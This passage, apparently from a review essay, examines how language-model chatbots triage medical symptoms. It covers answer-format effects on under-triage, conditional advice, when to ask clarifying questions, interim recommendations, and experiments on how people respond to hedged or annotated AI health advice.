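By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 prose answers in patient wording made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. In the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. No person checked these counts, so they are approximate.

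The 17% rate with the original prompt isn't comparable to ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the replication left out the original study's variations, such as a relative's remark playing down the symptoms. On the four basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health also missed just one. The variations can matter a lot. In a separate run on the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care 8 times out of 8 without such a remark and once out of 8 with it.

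### The clinician's audit and the asthma label

To check whether the judges were misreading the prose, a clinician reviewed 24 answers, deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases, without seeing the judges' scores. The clinician then reviewed the 15 most contested answers again and always agreed with at least one judge about what level of care the answer recommended. But the level the clinician would have chosen was within the benchmark's accepted range in fewer than half of those 15 cases. The clinician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, including same-day advice for the symptoms-only versions of both emergencies. In those two cases, the clinician also agreed with the judges that the answer meant C and considered C appropriate.

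The clinician did not accept D as the only defensible level for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. Asthma accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies in the original study, so if C is also defensible, most of those misses were disagreements about the label.

This is probably too strong a defense of ChatGPT Health. The symptoms-only version accounts for at most 16 of the 28 asthma misses, so at least 12 came from the version with measurements, in which carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood. All six newer models sent that patient to the emergency department every time they answered with a letter. The audit also relied on one clinician, while three physicians had used guidelines to set the original label.

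The format effect remains without the disputed cases. For the two ketoacidosis vignettes alone, the under-triage rate was 0% in both letter formats and 31% for prose in patient wording. All of those misses came from the symptoms-only version, which kept the D label but omitted the laboratory values, although someone with diagnosed type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home. The models' conditional answers relied on the patient to supply some of the missing information.

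### A format effect in both directions

Prose doesn't always lower the urgency of advice. In the same paper's first experiment, which used 17 scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction, five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when they answered ordinary patient messages in prose than under the exam-style prompt. In a closer test on an asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of letter answers but in all 25 prose answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

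Small changes in how a case is written may matter as much as the answer format. When answering with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers to that asthma case, but in all 16 answers to the original study's symptoms-only asthma vignette.

In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the effect inside three small open models, using the same 60 vignettes. With patient wording, answering in prose rather than by letter raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 for the larger Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B, though the last difference could easily be chance. When the two formats led to different levels of care, the levels were usually one step apart. When answering by letter, Gemma 3 4B tended to choose B where the right level was C. Shuffling which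 letter stood for which level raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its score in prose, so the layout of the options seems to explain most of that model's gap.

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect emergencies from the models' internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on activations from the case description (AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00), but at the last position before a letter answer the AUROC dropped to 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the format mainly affects the step where a model selects its answer.

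The conclusion is plausible, but these measurements support it only weakly. The models process text from left to right, and the format instructions came after the case description, so the format could not have affected the activations for the description. The scores just before the answer were also about as low before prose answers as before answers in the other format, and a loss that occurs in both formats can't by itself explain why their answers differ.

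Conditional answers explained little of the gap in these small models. The judges could use a fifth label, "deferred", for answers that left the level of care open until the patient supplied some fact, or that said to see a doctor without saying when. Both judges chose it for only four of Gemma 3 12B's 60 answers, two of Qwen3-8B's and none of Gemma 3 4B's. "Deferred" is a much narrower category than the conditional answers in the 60% figure for the leading models. The advice to the man with diabetes probably wouldn't count as deferred, because it says to get care today.

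One answer that did qualify was for a person with symptoms of high blood pressure. It recommended the emergency department for a reading over 180/120, a clinic the same or next day for a reading of 140 to 180, and an appointment within one to two weeks for anything lower. When the judges could use only the four letters, both scored this answer B, the level for its least urgent branch.

A clinician reviewed Gemma 3 12B's four deferred answers and considered three appropriate. But the clinician also read the model's answer to the symptoms-only asthma case as leaving the level of care open, and objected that the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

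### Reading to the end

The best argument for counting these answers as under-triage is that people act on what they notice first. A frightened person who reads "see your doctor today" may start looking for the clinic's phone number and never reach the paragraph about ketones. If the model has enough information to recommend the emergency department, opening with less urgent advice adds risk without helping the person.

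Hua and colleagues give an example of how hard such answers can be to use. When a person wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, ChatGPT-5.5 first advised them to sit or lie down and sip water. It then listed more than a dozen signs that called for emergency care, named some possible causes, and ended by asking about symptoms and recent food and drink. All of this is relevant, but a dizzy person has to search through it to find out what to do next.

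The opposing argument is that a conditional plan is good medicine when the deciding fact is missing and the patient can check it. A telephone nurse would also ask the man with diabetes for his ketone reading before choosing between a clinic and the hospital. Sending everyone with his symptoms to the emergency department would avoid the risk that someone stops partway through the advice, but it would include people whose ketone readings would have shown they could safely go elsewhere. On this view, the benchmark penalizes the model for saying what its advice depends on.

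Whether a conditional answer is better depends on how many people stop reading before the condition and how bad a delay is compared with an unnecessary trip. Suppose 100 people send the man's message, 40 of them have ketoacidosis, and a home test always detects it. Telling everyone to go to the emergency department causes 60 unnecessary trips. A conditional answer causes none if everyone follows it. But if 20% stop reading at "get seen today", 8 people with ketoacidosis go to a clinic and lose hours of treatment. The conditional answer is better only if one such delay is less bad than 7.5 unnecessary trips. If a delay is considered as bad as 10 trips, the conditional answer is better only when fewer than 15% stop reading there.

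If only 5 of the 100 had ketoacidosis, the risk would be below the 9% referral threshold, so the conditional answer would be better at that ratio even if nobody read to the end. Conditional advice is therefore most dangerous when an emergency is already likely, which is also when a benchmark is most likely to label the case D.

A model can avoid much of this risk by putting the more urgent advice first. "Go to the emergency department now unless you can check your ketones and they are normal" contains the same condition, but a person who stops reading halfway through would still go to the hospital. A judge would also be more likely to score it as D.

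Some evidence suggests that written advice can stay urgent when it has to say how soon to seek care. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots recognized 94.4% of emergencies when they chose a level from A to D, and 96.2% when they wrote one sentence that had to say how soon any medical assessment should happen. With the sentences, over-triage fell from about 46% of all answers to 40%, while under-triage stayed at 1.4%. Human coders agreed with the judge model on 82% of the sentences and with each other on 83%, more than the two people who checked the prose answers in *AcuityBench*.

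A single sentence has little room for a mild opening followed by a list of warning signs, which may be why urgency didn't fall. The messages also contained every fact needed to choose a level of care, so the chatbots had less reason to add conditions. The result may not hold for a message that leaves out the ketone reading.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also told models to reason like a frontline clinician, separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needs care, and then name one of four levels of care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90% of the vignettes right, compared with about 74% when it answered in ordinary prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67% with the instruction. Each configuration ran once, so the differences between models are uncertain. Even so, a product could easily combine an explanation with a clearly stated level.

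### What the format studies cannot separate

A higher under-triage rate in prose could mean that models recommend less urgent care when they write freely, or that they recommend the same care but the judge loses the urgent part when reducing the answer to a letter. Neither *AcuityBench* nor the replication can show how much each contributes, because both compare separate answers to the same case. The replication's discussion describes the prose and letter answers as identical advice, but its limitations section acknowledges that nobody knows whether the model that wrote "get seen today" would have chosen D for that answer. Scoring was also uneven, since the researchers read letters directly but relied on judges for prose.

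Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the model to choose a letter for the advice it has just written. If the model chose D for an answer that the judge had scored as C, the urgency would have been lost in the writing or the scoring. Researchers could also remove the conditions from an answer and have the judge score it again, to see how much the conditions affect the label.

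Even a perfect judge would score only the first message of a conversation. The man with diabetes can then test his ketones and report the result, after which the chatbot can recommend one level of care without conditions.

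## Asking for missing information before recommending a level of care

A chatbot can ask the patient for missing facts, which works in the case of the candy in the throat. But the patient can't tell it whether a swollen calf contains a clot or how seriously to take a remote chance of rabies. In those cases, the chatbot has to recommend a level of care while still uncertain.

### The value of one question

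Suppose a person has a 15% risk of an emergency, and a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The risk is below the referral threshold of about 17%, so without more information the person should not go to the emergency department. The expected harm of not sending them is equivalent to 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 unnecessary referrals, compared with 0.85 for sending them.

Now suppose the model can ask a question that 90% of people with an emergency would answer yes, but only 20% of the others would. Among 200 people with this risk, 30 have an emergency and 170 don't:

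| Answer | Emergencies | Others | Risk after the answer | Better advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 27 | 34 | 44% | Emergency department |
| No | 3 | 136 | 2% | Not the emergency department |

Acting on the answers misses 3 emergencies, which count as 15 unnecessary referrals, and causes 34 actual ones. The total is 49, or about 0.25 per person, compared with an expected harm of 0.75 without the question. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay and effort add less than 0.5 per person on the same scale.

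The same question can be worthless for someone with a different risk. An answer changes the odds of an emergency as follows:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{emergency})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{no emergency})}$$

Suppose 90% of people with a condition would answer yes to a question, as would 20% of people without it. A yes then multiplies the odds of the condition by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a no divides them by 8. If the advice changes at a risk of 17%, a yes can change it only for someone whose risk was already between about 4% and 17%, and a no can change it only for someone whose risk was between 17% and about 62%. For anyone below 4% or above 62%, the answer doesn't affect the advice.

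Two questions can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. For example, if someone has a 2% risk, a yes to the first question might raise it to 8%, which is still too low to change the advice. A second yes, to an equally good, independent question, would raise it to 29%. A model that looked only one question ahead would ask neither. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem as one reason choosing good questions is hard.

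### When asking is the wrong choice

A model should not ask questions first when the delay is dangerous. At a 50% risk, the question above still has some value, because a "no" would lower the risk to 11%. But the default at that risk is to send the person in, and asking first improves on that by the equivalent of only 0.15 unnecessary referrals per patient. That benefit disappears if the delay harms each emergency patient who answers "yes" by as much as a third of the harm of an unnecessary trip. A model should first tell a person with a headache, fever and a stiff neck to go now, and any questions can wait until the person is on the way.

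Asking is also pointless when every plausible answer leads to the same advice. Someone with a growing mole should see a doctor within weeks whether or not it itches. A physician might want to know about itching, family history and sunburn, but a chatbot that asks about them before recommending an appointment only gives the person more chances to give up before reaching the recommendation.

Finally, the person may not know the answer. Someone with asthma who has no peak flow meter can't report a reading, and some people will guess. If half of people answered yes whether or not they had an emergency, a model that acted on the answers would raise the expected loss at a 15% risk from 0.75 to 0.80. The model would do better not to ask, or to ask about something the person can observe, such as whether they can finish a sentence without stopping for breath.

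Telephone nurses work from protocols that, according to *ALLMTS* (2026), specify in advance which questions to ask for each complaint, in what order, and which level of care follows from each answer. The paper describes a system that uses a language model to apply such protocols. In that system, the first yes answer determines the level of care.

### What people leave out

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that safe triage consists mainly of gathering information, and that language models are badly suited to it. They describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot understands what she wrote but doesn't ask how quickly the pain peaked, and it assigns her to routine follow-up.

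A short description should make a physician more cautious, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary scan and the patient may not have thought to mention the fact that matters. But developers train models to continue text plausibly and to be helpful, and neither requires a model to notice what is missing. In a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, for example, when the history was cut to 20% of its full content, the share of cases in which a model recognized that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

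The first two steps are convincing. The third is too strong, because Yamin and colleagues found that most models' default decisions favored safety, and that stating how much worse one error is than the other could shift several of them. Models can evidently weigh the two errors differently when a prompt presents the decision that way. The simulation suggests that missing facts hardly affect a model's confidence, which is a narrower problem. Sivanathan and colleagues also warn against referring everyone whose history is incomplete, which would replace one indiscriminate rule with another.

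People may leave out more information when they describe symptoms to a chatbot than to a physician. University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment by Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*. The researchers asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a physician would read the reports. Reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for those meant for a physician. The effect appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

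A difference of 27 characters is small, but it is enough to leave out a detail such as "it peaked within seconds," which is 24 characters long. The researchers suspect that people doubt a machine can understand the particulars of their case, and that some worry about privacy. They recommend that developers show users examples of good descriptions and have the chatbot ask for missing details.

### How often models ask

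Early models rarely asked for missing information. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. The model started with only the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and could question a simulated patient who had the rest of the record. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models asked nothing in most cases, even though the prompt invited them to. The invitation also lowered their accuracy by 11.3% on average, compared with answering from the same limited facts with no option to ask.

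Part of the problem was that the models asked for information that wasn't in the record, then repeated the same questions. Removing the repeats and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. A separate step helped more. Before each turn, the model explained what it still didn't know and rated its confidence on a five-point scale, and it kept asking questions until the rating was high enough. This made GPT-3.5 22.3% more accurate than simply inviting it to ask questions had, but closed only about half the accuracy gap between starting with few facts and having all of them.

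*CARE-Bench* tests whether newer models ask for missing information at the right time during triage. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical conversations and patient messages, and disclosed each in one to three stages. At each stage, the model received everything the patient had revealed so far and wrote a reply. The correct reply took one of four actions: ask for information, advise home care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent professional care, or recommend urgent care. The main results cover 11 models and 269 stages from 123 cases set aside for testing.

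Asking for more information was the right action at 74 of those stages. With only the patient's text as a prompt, the models asked 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief and safe, and to ask targeted questions when the right action depended on more information, raised this rate to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending non-urgent care too early, which happened in 35% of these replies without the instruction and 42% with it.

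The instruction made models readier to recommend care in general, and it did not remove the tradeoff between missing people who need care and sending people who don't. These are the error rates of four models with the instruction:

| Model | Urgent care needed, not advised | Any professional care needed, none advised | Professional care advised, not yet warranted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
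| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 64%, but it failed to advise urgent care at 12 of the 51 stages that called for it, compared with 5 for GPT-5.5. Gemini Pro seldom recommended care at all, which largely explains its low rate of premature recommendations.

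Models did better once the patient had disclosed everything. On the public half of the test cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% over all stages and 73.9% at the final stage alone. This difference overstates how much the extra facts helped, because models were worst at asking for information, which is seldom the right action at the final stage. Across the whole test set, accuracy was already 66.9% at the stages with enough information, so about half the gain probably comes from excluding the stages without enough. Models took the right action at every stage of a case only 34.9% of the time.

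The rate of asking may be low partly because Hua and colleagues counted a reply as asking only if it recommended no current professional care. A reply such as "See a doctor tomorrow, and tell me whether you have a fever" would count as a care recommendation. Some of the premature advice may therefore have been provisional advice that included a question.

The labels are also less reliable than a physician panel's. GPT-5.5 drafted, checked and revised the cases and their labels. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment. Across the full benchmark, asking was labeled the right action at 286 stages. For 285 of them, the label came from reasoning about which facts were missing rather than from a recommendation by the original clinician. A physician might have been willing to recommend a level of care at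 many of these stages.

Replies had a limit of 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Hua and colleagues estimate that this limit may have caused errors in up to 9.1% of replies, but they counted only replies that were too mild. Their estimate would not include a reply that gave home-care advice and had a question cut off at the end.

A question can also get lost in a long answer, as it did when ChatGPT-5.5 gave the dizzy person self-care advice and emergency signs before asking anything. The benchmark's preferred reply asks for the missing facts and adds a brief precaution. The person needs an ambulance if they then report weakness on one side, but can probably stay home if they had skipped a meal and soon felt better.

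### Whether the answers improve the advice

The largest experiment with real users found that chatbots diagnose better when they interview people first. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, two with standard medical-history questions and two with questions the model chose. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more likely to have included it in their top five suggestions. There was no statistically significant difference between the standard questions and the model's own. However, the study measured diagnosis, and a better list of causes doesn't guarantee better advice about where to seek care.

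Recent models can also collect facts that bear on urgency when their task is to interview a patient. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, question a simulated emergency patient for up to ten rounds. Each model had uncovered about 53% of the available facts by the sixth round, and between 58% and 68% by the tenth.

In the study's main set of 4,041 simulated conversations, a simple statistical classifier estimated the patient's urgency level after each round. The entropy of its estimates, in natural-log units, fell from 1.61, the value for a blind guess among five levels, to about 1.04 after ten rounds. The answers removed about a third of the classifier's uncertainty. Its accuracy reached 59%, compared with 42% for always naming the most common level. Some of the remaining uncertainty reflects a crude classifier and inconsistent nurses,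 but some probably couldn't be removed by any interview.

More worryingly, models may make little use of the answers they get. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models transcripts of triage conversations, cut off at five different points. Agreement with the correct urgency level was no better at the end than after the first four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference, although the models could pick out warning signs from them when asked.

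In another test, the researchers let models and three clinicians decide when they had read enough of each of 50 conversations to choose a level. The clinicians waited longer, and their agreement with the correct levels was 0.89 to 0.94 on weighted kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. The best model reached 0.295. The models did poorly even though the right level was probably easier to see than in practice, since language models had written the conversations from records with a known level and clinicians rarely agree so closely on real triage.

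The models in that study ran with extended reasoning turned off, though turning it on helped only one of the smaller ones. If the result holds for current chatbots, a developer would have to check both that the model asks the right question and that changing the answer from "no" to "yes" changes the recommended level of care.

### What to say while waiting for an answer

A person might not reply to a chatbot's question because they are too ill, have put the phone down or have taken the question as a sign that nothing is urgent. The chatbot can send the question alone or also recommend what to do in the meantime.

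Suppose 100 people each have a 50% risk of an emergency, the model asks them the question from the earlier example, and 20 never reply. Assume those 20 do nothing if they received only the question, but go to the emergency department if they also received the advice "go to the emergency department now unless the answer is no".

| Reply | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
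| "Go now", no question | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Question alone | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Question with interim advice | 4 | 18 | 38 |

A missed emergency again counts as 5. Asking the question without interim advice does worse than not asking, because ten of the people who don't reply have an emergency. Adding interim advice to the question gives the best result.

The main argument for asking a question without giving interim advice is that people may take the advice and ignore the question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this from small interview studies at Google. Eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that first asked questions for several turns over one that answered immediately. In the next study, a chatbot placed its questions in or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. One participant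 described the questions as "rhetorical questions to consider."

But in the first study, nine of ten people also answered questions from the chatbot that gave its answer immediately, so length and placement seem to have been more of a problem than the presence of an answer. The researchers later moved the current best answer into a side panel and left the questions in the main conversation. In a blinded comparison, 130 participants rated this version more helpful and better tailored to them than ordinary Gemini, but had no clear preference for using either in future. The two versions differed in both layout and training, so the side panel may explain only part of the difference in ratings. *SymptomAI* also suggests that a model can give early answers while still asking useful questions. One of its interviewing versions gave a provisional diagnosis at every turn and another waited until the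 end, and both beat the user-led version.

A model should normally give an interim recommendation with its question, and keep both short. It should recommend the level of care it would choose if the person never answered. To someone who reports dizziness, it could reply, "Sit down now. Do you have chest pain, trouble speaking, or weakness on one side? If you do, or you aren't sure, call 911." The model can ask the question alone when a few hours without an answer would do no harm, as with a mild sore throat.

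Reassuring interim advice needs the most care, because it can end the conversation. Hua and colleagues point out that someone told to monitor their symptoms may leave before mentioning how long they have had them or what other illnesses they have. The model should not say "You can probably stay home" until the person has answered its questions. Until then, it can say what to do for the next few minutes and where to go if they can't answer.

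Benchmarks currently give little credit for replies that offer interim advice while asking for missing information. *CARE-Bench* counts such a reply as a failure to ask whenever the interim advice is to see a professional. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) grades health chatbots that can also book appointments. It gives no credit for questions asked after the chatbot has chosen a level of care and acted on it, though it allows the chatbot to skip most questions in an emergency. Withholding credit makes sense when the chatbot has already booked an appointment, but interim advice can still change after the user's next message. A fair test would answer the model's questions and then score its updated recommendation.

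## What people do with uncertain health advice

A chatbot can ask the right question, express uncertainty and recommend a sensible level of care, and the person may still do something else. Showing that uncertainty statements make advice safer therefore requires evidence about how people respond to them, as well as how models perform. Many people seek this advice when it could still affect their decisions. In a KFF survey that Hua and colleagues cite, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

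### People with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their normal sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

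Models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

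Participants often left out facts that mattered, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants were then little better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions that participants finally named were correct.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the person's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. When asked to explain their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

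That remark is the closest the experiment came to testing uncertainty, since the researchers didn't vary how the models expressed doubt. The scenarios weren't ambiguous either, because three physicians had revised each one until they agreed on a single level of care. The experiment measured the accuracy of choices that participants made about an imagined illness in 2024, using the models of the time. Newer models would probably give better advice, but people could still leave out a symptom or overlook the important sentence.

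Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people in experiments on health advice. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and its scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's scores. Several tests of whether chatbots ask good questions use simulated patients, so they can't show how a frightened person would respond.

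Better advice can improve people's choices, at least when they see it in full. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Participants then read a result the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT's.

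When ChatGPT changed people's choices, it usually made them more cautious. After reading its answer, 13% of participants chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. In cases that needed only self-care, correct choices fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. In emergencies, correct choices rose from 68% to 91% with ChatGPT, but too few people had an emergency case for the increase to be statistically significant.

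Interviews with another 24 people suggest why advice can raise urgency without improving accuracy. Some participants decided to see a doctor quickly because they found the advice confusing or overwhelming. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Participants also wanted numbers, but these didn't always help. After Ada listed a 4 in 100 chance of a fracture, one person decided to "go with the most likely" diagnosis instead. Someone who considers only the most likely diagnosis can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate probability.

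Advice could help some people choose the right level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone chose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for people without medical training.

### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, the main experiment on hedging in medical answers, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm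 not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. All four groups could search the internet.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9% for the no-hedge group. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), but neither effect was statistically significant.

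It would be easy to conclude that chatbots should hedge in the first person. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, moreover, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to. An exploratory analysis shows how often people ended up with the right answer:

| Answers people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
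| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| No hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") on some answers were more accurate than people who saw no hedges, even on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). The hedges may have made them warier of the other answers too, though the difference could be due to chance.

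The hedges were placed at random, so the table also shows what happens when correct advice is hedged. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. Both estimates are rough, but they explain why hedging looked useful here, with an AI that was wrong half the time. Random hedges on a model that is usually right could easily make its users less accurate. The people with no AI did best, at 74.2%.

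*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which did not test health advice, found that misplaced hedges reduced acceptance of right answers more than well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only answers they knew to be wrong, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%. In another condition, the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty, and 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of the right answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. If people responded the same way to correct advice to go to the emergency department, a misplaced hedge would keep many of them at home.

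Readers may also misunderstand why a system is uncertain. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 said the system could not answer the question, for example because it found nothing or found conflicting information. Only ten mentioned that the question might be hard. A reader with a swollen calf who blames the chatbot may look for a better one, even though a careful physician could be just as undecided.

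Impersonal wording may better convey that uncertainty comes from the sources or the question. People who saw it were more likely than the first-person group to attribute the uncertainty to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% vs. 41.3%) and less likely to attribute it to the AI's limitations (7.4% vs. 20.7%). The experiment measured agreement, accuracy and trust on factual questions, and participants did not have to decide whether to seek care.

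### Confidence scores, source labels and warnings

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used a similar test to compare ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people in the United States eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least sure of.

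None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it opened the linked sources less often (on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without it) and searched the web less often (24.7%, compared with 34.2%).

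The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. This only works if the scores are reliable, and models often give high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers deliberately kept such cases. A detailed display of uncertainty can therefore give people the impression that someone has already checked the answer. The experiment measured agreement, accuracy and checking, but again did not measure whether people sought care.

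*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that source labels and a prompt to check AI answers slightly raised people's intention to check them. The researchers showed 200 adults aged 60 or over in China screenshots of AI answers about travel and poor sleep. Half also saw source labels and a note that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check authoritative sources or ask a professional. Their intention to check averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the others. Intention to follow the advice was about the same in both groups (4.97 and 5.03).

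This study measured intentions, and its main evidence on actual checking was inconclusive. With the added notes, 42% of people opened an optional panel about sources, compared with 27% without them, but after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the difference could be due to chance. The labels were also generic, such as "authoritative source A", and didn't refer to real sources. Even if the effect is real, more checking isn't always good in triage. Spending an evening comparing websites is reasonable for someone with poor sleep, but it could delay urgent care for someone whose arm has just gone numb.

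Longer warnings about AI lowered people's trust in it without making them more confident about when to use it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or a series of cards that explained particular risks with example conversations. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI did not differ significantly between the two groups, averaging 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards.

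Some groups differed from the average. Compared with people who saw only the disclaimer, those who saw the cards were more confident about when to use AI if they had scored well on a short test of AI knowledge, and less confident if they said they don't much enjoy analytical thinking. All these outcomes were self-reported, and the experiment didn't test whether people's decisions became more accurate. Lower trust makes people safer only if they start to doubt bad advice more than good advice, and the warnings were about AI as a whole rather than a particular answer.

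### Advice that agrees with a first guess

Many people already have a theory about their symptoms when they consult a chatbot. Bean and colleagues noticed that several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answers could be. A confident yes may lead the person to stop considering other causes.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with their diagnosis. In 648 trials, 81 people read a description of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommendation designed to agree with them half the time. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale, while disagreement barely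 changed it (from 4.42 to 4.34).

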